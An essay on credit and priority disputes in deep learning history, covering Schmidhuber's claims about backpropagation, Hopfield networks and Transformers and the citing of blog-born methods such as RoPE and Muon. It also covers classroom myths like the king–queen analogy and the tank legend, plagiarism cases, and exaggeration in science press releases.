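In 2015 Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, reviewed the field in *Nature*. Schmidhuber (2015) listed nine objections in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, whose title uses a nickname he said the three had given themselves. He complained that on backpropagation they cited their own papers "plus a few others" but not its inventors. The review did say that several groups had discovered the idea independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and it cited Werbos's thesis, but it left out Linnainmaa and the control engineers. In his 2020 reply Hinton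 explained that he and his co-authors had not known the history when they first published in 1986, but this does not explain the omissions in the 2015 review.

In 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave the same three men the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, summarised his point-by-point critique of the association's reasons for the award and of the lecture that the winners published in 2021. He thought they had passed over work including Amari's networks of 1967 and 1972 and Kunihiko Fukushima's 1979 design for recognising images, the ancestor of the networks that LeCun made famous.

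Schmidhuber's language became harsher after Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In a post that Ciavarella copied to an engineering forum under the title *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*, he called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and said that the laureates had republished methods from Ukraine and Japan without citing the originals. He repeated the charge in March 2025, in reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a notice of a public discussion about the prize.

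"Plagiarism" normally means taking someone's work and passing it off as your own. In his history, Schmidhuber also writes of unintentional plagiarism, which as he uses the term can include rediscovering something without knowing of the earlier work. Most readers will take the word as an accusation of theft, which a missing citation doesn't prove. There is better evidence for the weaker charge that well-known researchers kept omitting earlier work after they had heard of it.

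Schmidhuber's essays have since covered other methods. *Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) is about ResNet, an image-recognition network from December 2015 and the subject of the most cited scientific article of this century. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction, F(x), to its input x and outputs x + F(x), so a signal can cross hundreds of layers without fading. His group's Highway Net, published in May 2015, had the same two terms, each with a learned gate that controls how much of it gets through. If both gates are fully open, the formula becomes ResNet's. His group therefore has a strong claim to the earlier version. The ResNet team showed that the design works without the gates, and won that year's main image-recognition contest with it.

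Schmidhuber's *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, published in September 2026, is about software that improves its own ability to improve, which several AI companies now advertise as a goal. He dates the first concrete algorithms to his own 1987 diploma thesis. The same month, the Tokyo company Sakana AI hired him as an adviser, and its announcement, *The Next Frontier* (2026), described him as "universally recognized" as the father of modern AI, with a link to one newspaper article as support. He has spent more than a decade disputing who founded the field, so the recognition is not universal. The announcement also names Fukushima and Amari as pioneers, as he has long asked others to do.

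### Amari's network and Hopfield's

The older paper supports his complaint about Hopfield. A Hopfield network stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. Every unit has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the program raises the weight between two units that agree in it and lowers the weight between two that disagree. To recall a pattern, it starts from the damaged copy, and each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values until no unit changes.

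Amari's 1972 paper describes a network of threshold units that learns patterns presented to it, holds them as stable states and recalls them despite noise. Hopfield published ten years later. Amari therefore has priority for the memory itself, and the name "Hopfield network" misleads readers who take it to mean that Hopfield came first. Some writers use "Amari-Hopfield network".

Schmidhuber slightly understates Hopfield's contribution when he says that Hopfield's paper republished the network and analysed how much it could store. Hopfield did estimate the capacity, at about 15 patterns for every 100 units, but he also gave each state of the network an energy, E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where s is a unit's value and w the weight between two units. If units switch one at a time, and only when their value disagrees with the sign of the total they receive, each switch lowers the energy. The network has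 a limited number of states, so it must eventually settle. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, which gave them a way into the subject. A fair summary is that Amari described the memory in 1972 and Hopfield explained it in the language of physics in 1982.

### The 1991 network and the Transformer

The claim about Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, is harder to settle. Schmidhuber writes in his history that, apart from one normalising step, he published Transformers with "linearized self-attention" in March 1991. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017.

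Attention lets the network draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. Each earlier word has a key k, a list of numbers used to find it, and a value v, the information it can pass on. The current word has a query q. The network scores each key by multiplying its numbers by those in the same positions in the query and adding the products, written k·q. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its score.

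With raw scores, the result is v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) and so on. Factoring the query out of the sum gives Wq, where W is a grid of numbers formed by adding together one piece for each earlier word, built from that word's key and value. A network can therefore keep one grid, add to it word by word and apply it to each query. Schmidhuber's 1991 system had this structure. One network learned to make quick changes of this kind to the weights of another, which is why he called it a fast weight programmer.

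The 2017 Transformer puts its raw scores through softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. Each share depends on the query and all the keys together, so the query can no longer be factored out of the sum, and no fixed-size matrix can replace the list of keys. Schmidhuber's claim is accurate because the word "linearized" marks this difference. The shorter version, "Schmidhuber invented the Transformer in 1991", leaves that word out.

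The Transformer added more than softmax in 2017. A blogger who writes as akmaier compares it with Schmidhuber's earlier work in a sympathetic essay, *Five Months in Munich* (2026). The essay credits Vaswani and colleagues with combining several attention steps side by side, information about word order and a form that suited the available hardware, among other parts, which "turned attention into a general-purpose workhorse on real corpora". A write-up can fairly say that Schmidhuber published a close relative of attention 26 years before Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer.

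His histories are a very good way to find old papers, including many by people he has no connection with, such as Linnainmaa and the Ukrainian Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained many-layered networks in 1965. They are less reliable on how much of the later work those papers already contained, so readers have to check each claim about that.

### Ideas, demonstrations and prizes

LeCun answered the 2015 critique in general terms because he thought a point-by-point reply would be useless. According to a summary on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, titled *深度学习大神也撕逼?* (roughly, "Do even the gods of deep learning brawl?"), he argued that plenty of people had thought of the chain rule or of image networks like his, but had not understood how to use these ideas in machine learning or had not got them to work.

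This is a fair description of some of the precursors, but not all. Linnainmaa's code worked for the problem he set himself, Werbos's method worked on his forecasting model, and Fukushima's 1979 network ran. LeCun could more easily defend the narrower claim that none of them had persuaded other researchers that large networks were worth training.

Tim Dettmers (2017) defended a similar position in a blog post. He imagines a person who has every idea in deep learning but can't speak, write or program, so nobody could know that this person deserved credit. A second person understands the ideas and explains them to the world, and a third turns them into working software. Neither of these two could have achieved anything alone, so Dettmers gives ideas, communication and implementation a third of the credit each. If one person has the idea and a thousand explain it, the inventor still gets a third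 and each explainer gets one three-thousandth.

Critics on Reddit told Dettmers that science credits whoever had the idea. He replied that he was discussing a different question, credit for an idea's impact. A genius who kept every discovery in a notebook locked away until the last day of humanity would have invented everything but had no influence. Much of the argument about backpropagation comes from confusing these two questions. Linnainmaa can have priority even if no neural-network researcher ever read his thesis, and Hinton can deserve a prize for impact without having invented the method.

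Dettmers had personal reasons to write the post. As a master's student he had published a popular history of deep learning that assigned credit by impact. By his account, an adviser who believed that only the first publication counts scolded him in class, and he rewrote the history to match that view. He says he was ashamed of the result and stopped blogging for two years. Readers of the revised history had no way of knowing that its author disagreed with it.

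Prize committees mix credit for being first with credit for changing practice. The Turing Award honoured conceptual and engineering breakthroughs that made neural networks important to computing, so a demonstration that changed practice clearly qualifies. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* gives the reason as "foundational discoveries and inventions", which raises the question of who made them first. The longer announcement, quoted in INFLPR's *2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, says that Hopfield "created an associative memory", but Amari had already created one.

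The Nobel announcement credits Hinton with the Boltzmann machine, a method that finds properties in data by itself, so the question of who invented backpropagation is mostly irrelevant to the prize. Wadhwa (2024) raised backpropagation in the second sentence of *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, and the critic Gary Marcus likewise argued for Werbos in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*. Marcus wrote that "good marketing does not imply priority", just as Voltaire's promotion of Newton in Europe did not make Voltaire the discoverer. He is right about priority, but a prize for the Boltzmann machine did not deny Werbos credit for backpropagation.

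Prize rules cause some of the narrowing of credit. A science Nobel can go to at most three people, and the committee doesn't choose people who have died, which ruled out Rumelhart and Ivakhnenko. News stories about a prize rarely have room for the wider community, but Hinton told the University of Toronto's *In his words* that he saw his Nobel as recognition of "a large community of people", and he thanked Rumelhart by name.

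### What sociologists add

Quarrels like these are much older than deep learning. Newton and Leibniz fought over calculus, and in 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists, who are supposed to care only about knowledge, fight so bitterly about who came first. He didn't think vanity was enough to explain it. Scientists give their findings away and get only recognition in return, so losing priority means losing their whole reward. Merton also thought that most discoveries are made independently by several people. Both points fit backpropagation, which was discovered independently at least four times, and they make Schmidhuber's persistence look less odd than his opponents suggest.

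In a 1968 paper, Merton described the Matthew effect, named after the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. When a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, or write a paper together, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and later acknowledged that she should have been a co-author.

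The Matthew effect explains how Hinton went from second author to being credited as sole inventor. As he became famous in the 2010s, later writers kept only the one of the three names that their readers knew. The effect does not explain why people missed Linnainmaa and Werbos in the first place. In 1986 neither Rumelhart nor Hinton was famous outside the field, and a Finnish thesis on rounding errors would have been hard for anyone to find. Merton also saw some use in the effect, because a well-known name gets a finding read. The 1986 paper may be a similar case, since the method finally spread when people with an audience took it up.

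Stephen Stigler, a historian of statistics, proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy and, to make the law true of itself, credited Merton with discovering it. The Hopfield network fits the law. But the law is partly a joke, and it only describes names. People name a tool when they start to use it, usually after whoever introduced them to it, so an old name is much better evidence of who spread a method than of who discovered it.

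### Four rules for sharing credit

The simplest rule is to cite both the earliest source you know of and the one you learned from. For backpropagation, this usually means Linnainmaa and the 1986 paper. The rule takes only one extra reference and makes writers acknowledge where they got the idea, but it leaves out Werbos, who came in between. Citing the earliest source can also become a formality, and Liu suspects that people now cite Linnainmaa's thesis for completeness without having read it.

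Schmidhuber's rule of separating invention from popularisation is more useful to the reader. It works better with a third category, demonstration, because Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did more than publicise backpropagation. An account using all three categories might read: "Seppo Linnainmaa published the method in 1970, and Paul Werbos later proposed it for neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, unaware of this earlier work, rediscovered the method and showed in 1986 that networks could use it to learn useful features." A writer with room for only one name can still choose an accurate verb, as in "Hinton helped to show what backpropagation could do".

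Many journals already ask authors to list their contributions by role, such as having the idea, writing the software or running the experiments. Such lists would help with prizes and press releases, where people treat the order of names as a measure of importance. But they cover only the people on the paper, so a list could show what Williams did in 1986 and would leave out Werbos. Putting numbers on the roles doesn't help much either. Dettmers tried it with a ranking formula similar to the one behind Google's search engine, on a chain in which one person has all the ideas, a second merely passes them on and a third explains them to the world. The formula gave the go-between the highest share, 43%. Dettmers took this as an insight into how much such people matter, but the go-between scored highest mostly because every link in the chain runs through the middle.

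The last rule is to publish a correction when you learn of an earlier source, and to attach it to the original claim. Hinton has repeatedly corrected the record about backpropagation on Reddit and in interviews, but readers of Honda's press release won't see those corrections. A commenter on Dettmers's post offers a better precedent. In 1951 Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published a theorem about finding the best solution under constraints, which became known as the Kuhn-Tucker theorem. Mathematicians later found it in William Karush's 1939 master's thesis. Many textbooks now call it the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker theorem, so students learn all three names with the result, although other textbooks still use the old name.

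## Writing explainers and teaching courses

Textbooks that added Karush's name to the Kuhn-Tucker theorem changed what later students learned about its history. People who explain deep learning have the same influence, usually without an editor or reviewer. Most learners never open the original paper, so they rely on the names, dates and caveats their teacher passes on.

### The case for explainers

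*Research Debt* (2017), by Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher known for his illustrated blog posts, and the designer Shan Carter, compares a research field to a mountain. Newcomers must climb through everything earlier researchers found, and their own discoveries make the mountain higher for the next group. People treat the climb as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter thought good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could make it far easier. They called the shortage of such explanations research debt, by analogy with technical debt, the programming shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

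A writer explains an idea once, but every reader has to work out whatever is unclear. Olah's average post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save almost 28 hours. Few explainers have that many readers, but a teacher who spends a working day on a clearer diagram for 200 students makes up for that time if it saves each of them two and a half minutes.

Olah and Carter added that explaining an idea often means rebuilding it with better notation or pictures, which can take as much understanding as discovering it. They believed many researchers wanted to do this work but that their field didn't treat it as a real research contribution.

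Reviewers for the online journal Distill judged the quality of the explanation as well as the science, and the journal required authors to describe their work in terms that matched the results. Distill also made credit visible. *Research Debt* ends by stating that Olah did most of the writing and Carter drew the illustrations, then gives a citation to copy, a link to all later changes and a licence that lets anyone reuse the text and diagrams with credit. The editors also offered authors a neutral place to publish, because readers of a personal blog tend to credit its owner and overlook outside contributors.

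In 2018 Distill's editors believed that the journal mainly served researchers by "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts" (Distill, 2018). They had given up that belief by 2 July 2021, when they announced a one-year hiatus that has since become indefinite (Distill, 2021). They had concluded that open-minded institutions took good explainers seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. Authors mostly lacked time and the rare combination of scientific and design skills.

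Distill's volunteer editors were exhausted. They had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and prose of some early articles, enough work to deserve co-authorship. But an editor who becomes a co-author can't judge the article impartially, and critics already complained that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. The editors recommended that most authors publish their own work instead. Their account is based on one small journal, but they had good reason to want their original plan to succeed.

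### Citing an explainer

Self-published explainers had already reached large audiences. Olah's *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015) and Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* (2018) are standard introductions to the LSTM and the Transformer. Both posts name and link to the original research, so readers can easily cite the original paper alongside the post.

Finding the original source takes some care. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, but Olah's diagram includes a forget gate, which decides how much of the network's memory to erase at each step. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added that gate a few years later. A student who copies the diagram and cites only the 1997 paper wrongly credits that paper with the forget gate. Olah named Gers and Cummins in a footnote, but readers who copy only the picture lose it.

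Readers of *The Illustrated Transformer* may mistake the 2017 design it describes for the one current chatbots use. Alammar explained a network that translated sentences, with one half for reading the input and another for writing the output. Most chatbots use only a version of the second half. A lecturer can cite Alammar for a clear account of the 2017 design, but needs another source for how current models work.

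### When the informal text came first

Some methods, including three widely used ones, have no earlier paper to find because their inventors first described them in a lecture or blog post.

In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton presented RMSprop, a way to choose how far each correction moves each weight, in his online course on the education platform Coursera. Backpropagation calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing that weight affects the error. RMSprop keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. In Hinton's version, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest squared gradient. The program then divides each correction by the square root of that average. A weight with gradients always around 100 therefore moves by a similar amount to one with gradients always around 0.01, so one step size can suit both.

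RMSProp had no paper, so researchers cited the lecture. The usual reference names Tijmen Tieleman, Hinton's student, before Hinton and gives the lecture number and the year. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", which introduced a method that combines an average like RMSProp's with an average of the gradients themselves, cites the lecture that way. DeepMind's researchers linked to the slides in their 2015 *Nature* paper on Atari games. A slide can therefore serve as a source, but this one gave readers less to check than a paper would have because it came without a full set of experiments.

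Attention compares words by multiplying their lists of numbers, which by itself ignores word order. Rotary position embedding adds information about order by splitting each list into pairs and treating each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It turns each arrow by an angle θ for every position in the text, so a word's arrows turn by 5θ in position 5 and by 8θ in position 8. The comparison depends on the angle between the two words' arrows, which changes by 3θ. The change would be the same for positions 105 and 108, so the comparison reflects how far apart two words are, wherever they occur. Different pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock.

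Jianlin Su, then at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, described rotary position embedding on his Chinese-language blog in March 2021. In April he and five colleagues posted the RoFormer preprint in English. The same month EleutherAI, a group of mostly volunteer researchers, published an English blog post that credited Su, explained the method and reported its own tests. EleutherAI's members then used the method in their open language model GPT-J, and Meta later used it in LLaMA.

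Later papers usually cite RoFormer for rotary position embeddings. That citation gives the right first author but leaves out the March 2021 blog post that introduced the method and EleutherAI's part in spreading it. RoFormer also appeared in a journal in 2024, so citing only that version dates the idea three years late.

Muon is a method for training the grids of weights in a neural network. Ordinary corrections to a grid tend to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon averages recent gradients and adjusts the resulting grid until it is about equally strong in every direction. Finding that grid exactly is slow, so the program approximates it by repeated multiplication. The simplest version repeatedly replaces each strength x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. A strength of 0.5 becomes about 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and almost exactly 1.

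Keller Jordan developed Muon in 2024 while competing to train a small language model as fast as possible, and described it in a blog post that December. He credited specific contributions to collaborators, including Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, whose paper had recommended the multiplication trick. He also discussed a 2022 method by Mark Tuddenham and colleagues that equalised gradients in a similar way but applied the steps in a different order. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that a modified Muon needed about half the computation of AdamW, a standard version of Adam. That July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model trained with a further variant of Muon.

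Jordan never wrote a formal paper on Muon, and Moonshot's researchers cited his post as they would a paper. He said that impressive results in a paper told him little about whether a training method worked, and that he trusted speed contests more. Rivals in a contest can check a method by running the code and trying to beat it. But the contest that tested Muon used a small model, and it took Moonshot's experiments to show that Muon also worked on large ones.

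| Method | First public account | Usual citation | What the citation can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | Hinton's online course, 2012 | The lecture | How little evidence came with the slide |
| Rotary position embedding | Su's blog, March 2021 | The RoFormer paper | The blog post and EleutherAI's role |
| Muon | Jordan's code and blog post, 2024 | The blog post | The 2022 method that Jordan discussed |

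In all three cases the main inventor kept the credit. Hinton was famous, Su was first author of the paper that followed, and Jordan supplied a citation for others to copy. An unknown inventor who neither wrote a paper nor supplied a citation would probably get less credit.

### King, man, woman and queen

Teachers can also correct earlier write-ups that simplified a result. Introductory courses often show the sum "king − man + woman = queen". The sum uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the words that appear near them. The program subtracts the numbers for "man" from those for "king", adds those for "woman" and looks for the word whose numbers are closest to the result.

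*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the embedding method word2vec. In the introduction, Mikolov and colleagues write, citing earlier work, that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to "queen". They add later, in brackets, that they "discard the input question words during this search", so the program can't answer "king", "man" or "woman".

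*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated the standard analogy test without the rule that stops the program from answering with a word from the question. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The program now usually returned the second word of the question, giving "man is to king as woman is to king". The accuracy of a variant that multiplies and divides similarities instead of adding and subtracting them fell from 75% to 47%.

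Invented positions on a map show how this can happen. Suppose "king" is at (10, 0), "queen" is at (12, 4), and going from "man" to "woman" means moving two steps to the right. Adding that move to "king" gives (12, 0), which is two steps from "king" and four from "queen". The result stays close to "king" because "man" and "woman" have similar embeddings. The real program compares directions rather than distances, but the effect is similar.

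"King" and "queen" also differ in more than gender. *ICA Lens* (2026) describes an analysis that split the embeddings in the language model Qwen 3.5 2B into components that people can label. Both words had a strong "royal" component. "Queen" also had components for "woman, female" and for the letter Q, while "king" had one for the letter K.

The lesson still contains a real discovery. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why sums like "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen" work. They assume that each word has a set of attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and that each attribute multiplies the chance of another word appearing nearby by its own factor. Word-embedding methods work roughly with logarithms of those chances, and a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Each attribute then adds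 a fixed amount to a word's embedding, so the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

The sum is exact in that idealised model. Real text is messier, but Korchinski and colleagues found that their model agreed well with word statistics from Wikipedia. The pattern also remains when researchers delete from the text every pairing of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart.

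A teacher can say that "queen" is the closest word apart from the three in the analogy question. Students can check this by running the search with and without the rule that excludes those three words. They should also look up the nearest neighbours of "king" with no arithmetic, because critics cited by Nissim and colleagues suspect that many correct answers are words that were already neighbours.

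Excluding the input words from the possible answers matters more when teachers use analogies to demonstrate prejudice. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (Tufino, 2025) describes a three-hour class for about twenty master's students in Padua. The students completed "man is to surgeon as woman is to" and got "nurse", which Tufino interprets as a stereotype in the training text. His program uses the search function in Gensim, a software library that Nissim and colleagues list among those that exclude the input words, so it could not have returned "surgeon" whatever the training text contained.

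When Nissim and colleagues let the search return the input words, the embeddings completed "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor". With the input words excluded, the first answer was "gynecologist". The famous answer, "nurse", came from asking about "he" and "she". The answer "doctor" doesn't show that the embeddings are free of prejudice, because the unrestricted search tends to repeat the second word whatever the question. Nissim and colleagues say that embeddings do contain human biases and that other tests measure them better.

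They also found that researchers had chosen which answers to report. In the first version of a 2019 paper on racial bias, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally asked their question the wrong way round and still found the prejudice they expected. In a later version, one biased answer they reported ranked, on average, about 7,000th in the program's list. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed examples from this work in the opening speech of its 2019 conference.

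### The tank story

Many courses warn students about bad training data with a story about tanks. The army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it passes every test. It then fails on new photographs because it has learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. All the training pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and all those without were taken on sunny ones.

In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for the source of the tank story. The earliest version he could quote came from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI, who called the story a "legend". In a book the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly identical words but left out "legend". Neither text gives a source. Kaufman also thought the story's appeal was a reason to doubt it, because it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts.

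*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, collects many more versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. The Dreyfuses put the tanks in sunshine, while later tellers put them under cloud. A 2002 lecture at Rice University moved the events to the Gulf War and had the tanks firing wildly on hazy days. One man, recalling 1984, said the learners were pigeons rather than a neural network. A computer-architecture textbook presented the project as fact, saying that it used 200 photographs and embarrassed the Pentagon.

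The most likely origin is a question after a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier where someone described a network that detected tanks. Fredkin stood up and said that the tank picture was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other picture on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't say that anyone had tested this.

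Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall worked on a real project to recognise tanks in aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford, and published a paper in 1964. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. His team processed the images to remove overall brightness, so this system probably couldn't have made the mistake in the story.

Branwen's essay proposes that Fredkin's question was about this project and that people later retold it as fact. Nobody has confirmed the link. A failure could still be documented in classified reports, but after decades of searching no one has produced a first-hand account of one.

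True examples teach the danger better than the story does, since students can look up what happened and how the researchers noticed. Some teachers still defend the story because the danger it describes is real. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was photographing 54 classes of insects in alcohol, and his student workers photographed one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days. The trained network did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich concluded that researchers should randomise the order even if they don't know what they are guarding against.

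A replacement story needs checking too. Students often hear about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind the wolves. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained that network badly on purpose in 2016, to test whether people could spot the fault when shown what the network relied on. A 2017 article described it as an accidental failure.

### Siraj Raval's course and paper

Siraj Raval, an American YouTuber with nearly 700,000 subscribers, made short, funny videos about machine learning and presented other people's work as his own. In 2019 he sold a ten-week course called "Make Money with Machine Learning" for $199.

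Raval promised to admit no more than 500 students but enrolled over 1,200. According to Plagiarism Today's *Why Siraj Raval's Plagiarism is the Future of Plagiarism*, two students who had registered together discovered this when they were invited to separate chat groups. Students complained of confusing lectures, mistakes and an absent teacher. Boykis (2019), in *The curse of being Big on the Internet*, quotes a report in The Register that at least 250 had received refunds. On 22 September Raval apologised on Twitter and promised to repay students who had asked within 30 days of buying the course.

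Three weeks later Andrew Webb, a machine-learning engineer, ran Raval's paper "The Neural Qubit" through an online plagiarism checker. The paper contained large passages from work by Nathan Killoran, Seth Lloyd and their co-authors on neural networks for quantum computers. Webb posted the matching passages on 12 October. Raval admitted the next day that the paper was "partly plagiarized", and said he had made it and a video in one week to keep to his schedule of two videos a week. He removed both. TNW's *Popular blockchain influencer gets caught plagiarizing academic paper* reported that a workshop he was due to give at the European Space Agency had been cancelled.

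Raval had also used other programmers' code in his videos. He often named them, but only in the text file that accompanied his code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Plagiarism Today points out that this may have satisfied the code's licences, but that most viewers would never have opened the file and would have assumed the code was his. He later posted two video apologies. In one, he blamed "selfishness and ego" and read out a list of developers he had failed to credit, according to Garisto's *YouTube science videos are riddled with scams, plagiarism, and misinformation*.

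Boykis, a data scientist, thinks beginners often write better tutorials because they remember what confused them. In her view, Raval's mistake was presenting himself as an authority from the start, and the interviewers who promoted him never asked about his experience. Users of a machine-learning forum on Reddit had complained two years earlier that he recited other people's tutorials, but Demis Hassabis had praised his work and Elon Musk had shared it.

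As Garisto notes, Raval's case isn't evidence that video teachers in general copy. Academics copy too. Carlini (2022), in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, found that a long survey of large AI models had taken text from at least a dozen papers, including one of his own. But paid courses offer a particular temptation to copy. Global Times reported that the Chinese influencer Li Yizhou sold about 250,000 sets of AI lessons in 2023 for some 50 million yuan, then faced refund demands and copyright disputes with developers.

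### Rules for notes and courses

Raval's readme file shows why it matters where a credit appears. A link to the original belongs where learners will see it, whether beside a written explanation, on a slide or in the video itself. An explanation of rotary embedding would link to RoFormer and to Su's blog post. Some YouTubers now list their sources in the description box under a video, and Garisto reports that the German YouTuber Rezo published a 13-page list of sources for one video. Such lists help people check claims, but they don't show which source a sentence came from unless the author marks it.

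Notes also need two dates: when they were written and when they were last checked. "Large models now use Muon" will mislead readers in a few years, whereas "Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon in 2025" will stay true. When the notes change, a short list of corrections helps former students see what to unlearn. Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel, went further and removed two videos that no longer met its standards.

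Teachers should mark conjecture in the sentence that contains it. For example, they can say that the inventors of batch normalisation suggested one reason for its success and that later experiments found evidence against it. Similarly, a lecturer who still wants to tell the tank story can call it a legend, as the Dreyfuses did when they first told it, and follow it with Dietterich's insect example.

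Figures and code need credit where they appear, with a note of any changes. A caption might read "Diagram by Jay Alammar, *The Illustrated Transformer*, 2018; labels translated". A comment at the top of a program can include the programmer's name, link to the source and list the teacher's changes, so that students who copy the file also copy the credit.

Crediting a source is separate from having permission to reuse it, which a licence can grant. Distill's licence, Creative Commons Attribution, permits copying and adaptation, even in a paid course, if the user names the author, links to the licence and notes any changes. It doesn't cover figures borrowed from elsewhere, whose captions begin "Figure from". Alammar's licence forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms, so a company selling a course needs his permission to use the diagrams. Many open-source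 code licences require users to keep the copyright notice. If a page has no licence, the author has usually kept all rights, and a teacher has to ask permission for any use beyond what the law allows for quotation or the classroom.

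## Reporting a result in the press

A reporter may have only one afternoon to write a story, and most readers will never see a correction. Reporting a result takes four steps: reading the paper behind the press release, finding an independent expert, asking what the researchers compared, and writing the headline last. Reporters in a hurry skip steps, and each omission leads to different mistakes.

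### Reading the paper behind the release

A press release includes a headline, a quotation and a summary already written like a news story. In the invented X-ray study, the press release leaves out the portable scanners, so a reporter who is short of time should first read the paper's appendix and any limitations section.

The best evidence on where exaggeration enters comes from health news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 news stories about them. They checked whether the releases and stories went beyond the papers by giving readers more direct advice, claiming a cause where the study had found only a correlation, or applying research on animals or cells to people.

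Depending on the type of claim, 33% to 40% of the releases exaggerated. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the work on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated.

| Type of claim | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
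|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals or cells to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

News stories rarely exaggerated causal claims or animal research unless the press release already had, and this strong pattern held up in the second study. The link for advice disappeared in that study, perhaps because advice is hard to score. If a reporter covering a study of chocolate and heart disease added a warning not to eat too much chocolate, the researchers had to count the warning as exaggeration.

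Neither study proves that the releases caused the exaggeration, since a press officer and a reporter may each be tempted to exaggerate a striking finding. But reporters do read press releases, so the releases are the most likely explanation. Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who usually approve a release before it goes out. They measured exaggeration against the published paper, so they did not count any in the paper itself.

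Press officers may exaggerate because they expect more coverage. In both British studies, exaggerated releases got slightly more coverage, but the differences could have been due to chance. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues cite, found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, though the margin of error only just excluded no effect.

Members of the same Cardiff group then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They worked with nine British press offices on 312 releases, which led to 2,257 news items, and suggested changes to drafts chosen at random. One change matched the main claims to the evidence, using "may" or "is linked to" for a correlation and a plain causal verb for an experiment. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.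 Releases in the control group got a trivial edit, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

The trial found a small effect on news headlines, which matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had suggested matching claims and 52% when they had not. The difference for the main claims in the text could have been due to chance. The press offices had already become more careful on their own, so 82% of control releases had well-matched main claims, compared with 91% in the other group, which left little difference between the groups to test.

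When Adams and colleagues grouped releases by their final wording, the gaps were much larger. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a release that matched it and 32% after one that didn't. A fifth of news items explained whether the study could show cause when the release had done so, and almost none did otherwise. This comparison is not randomised, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the gaps. The result on coverage is more useful to a press officer worried about losing it, because 55% of releases reached the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims.

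Public criticism may have helped to make press releases more accurate. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 28% of releases about correlations overstated the evidence for causation in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after the first Cardiff study had received wide publicity. Both figures have wide margins of error, and the fall could be a natural fluctuation.

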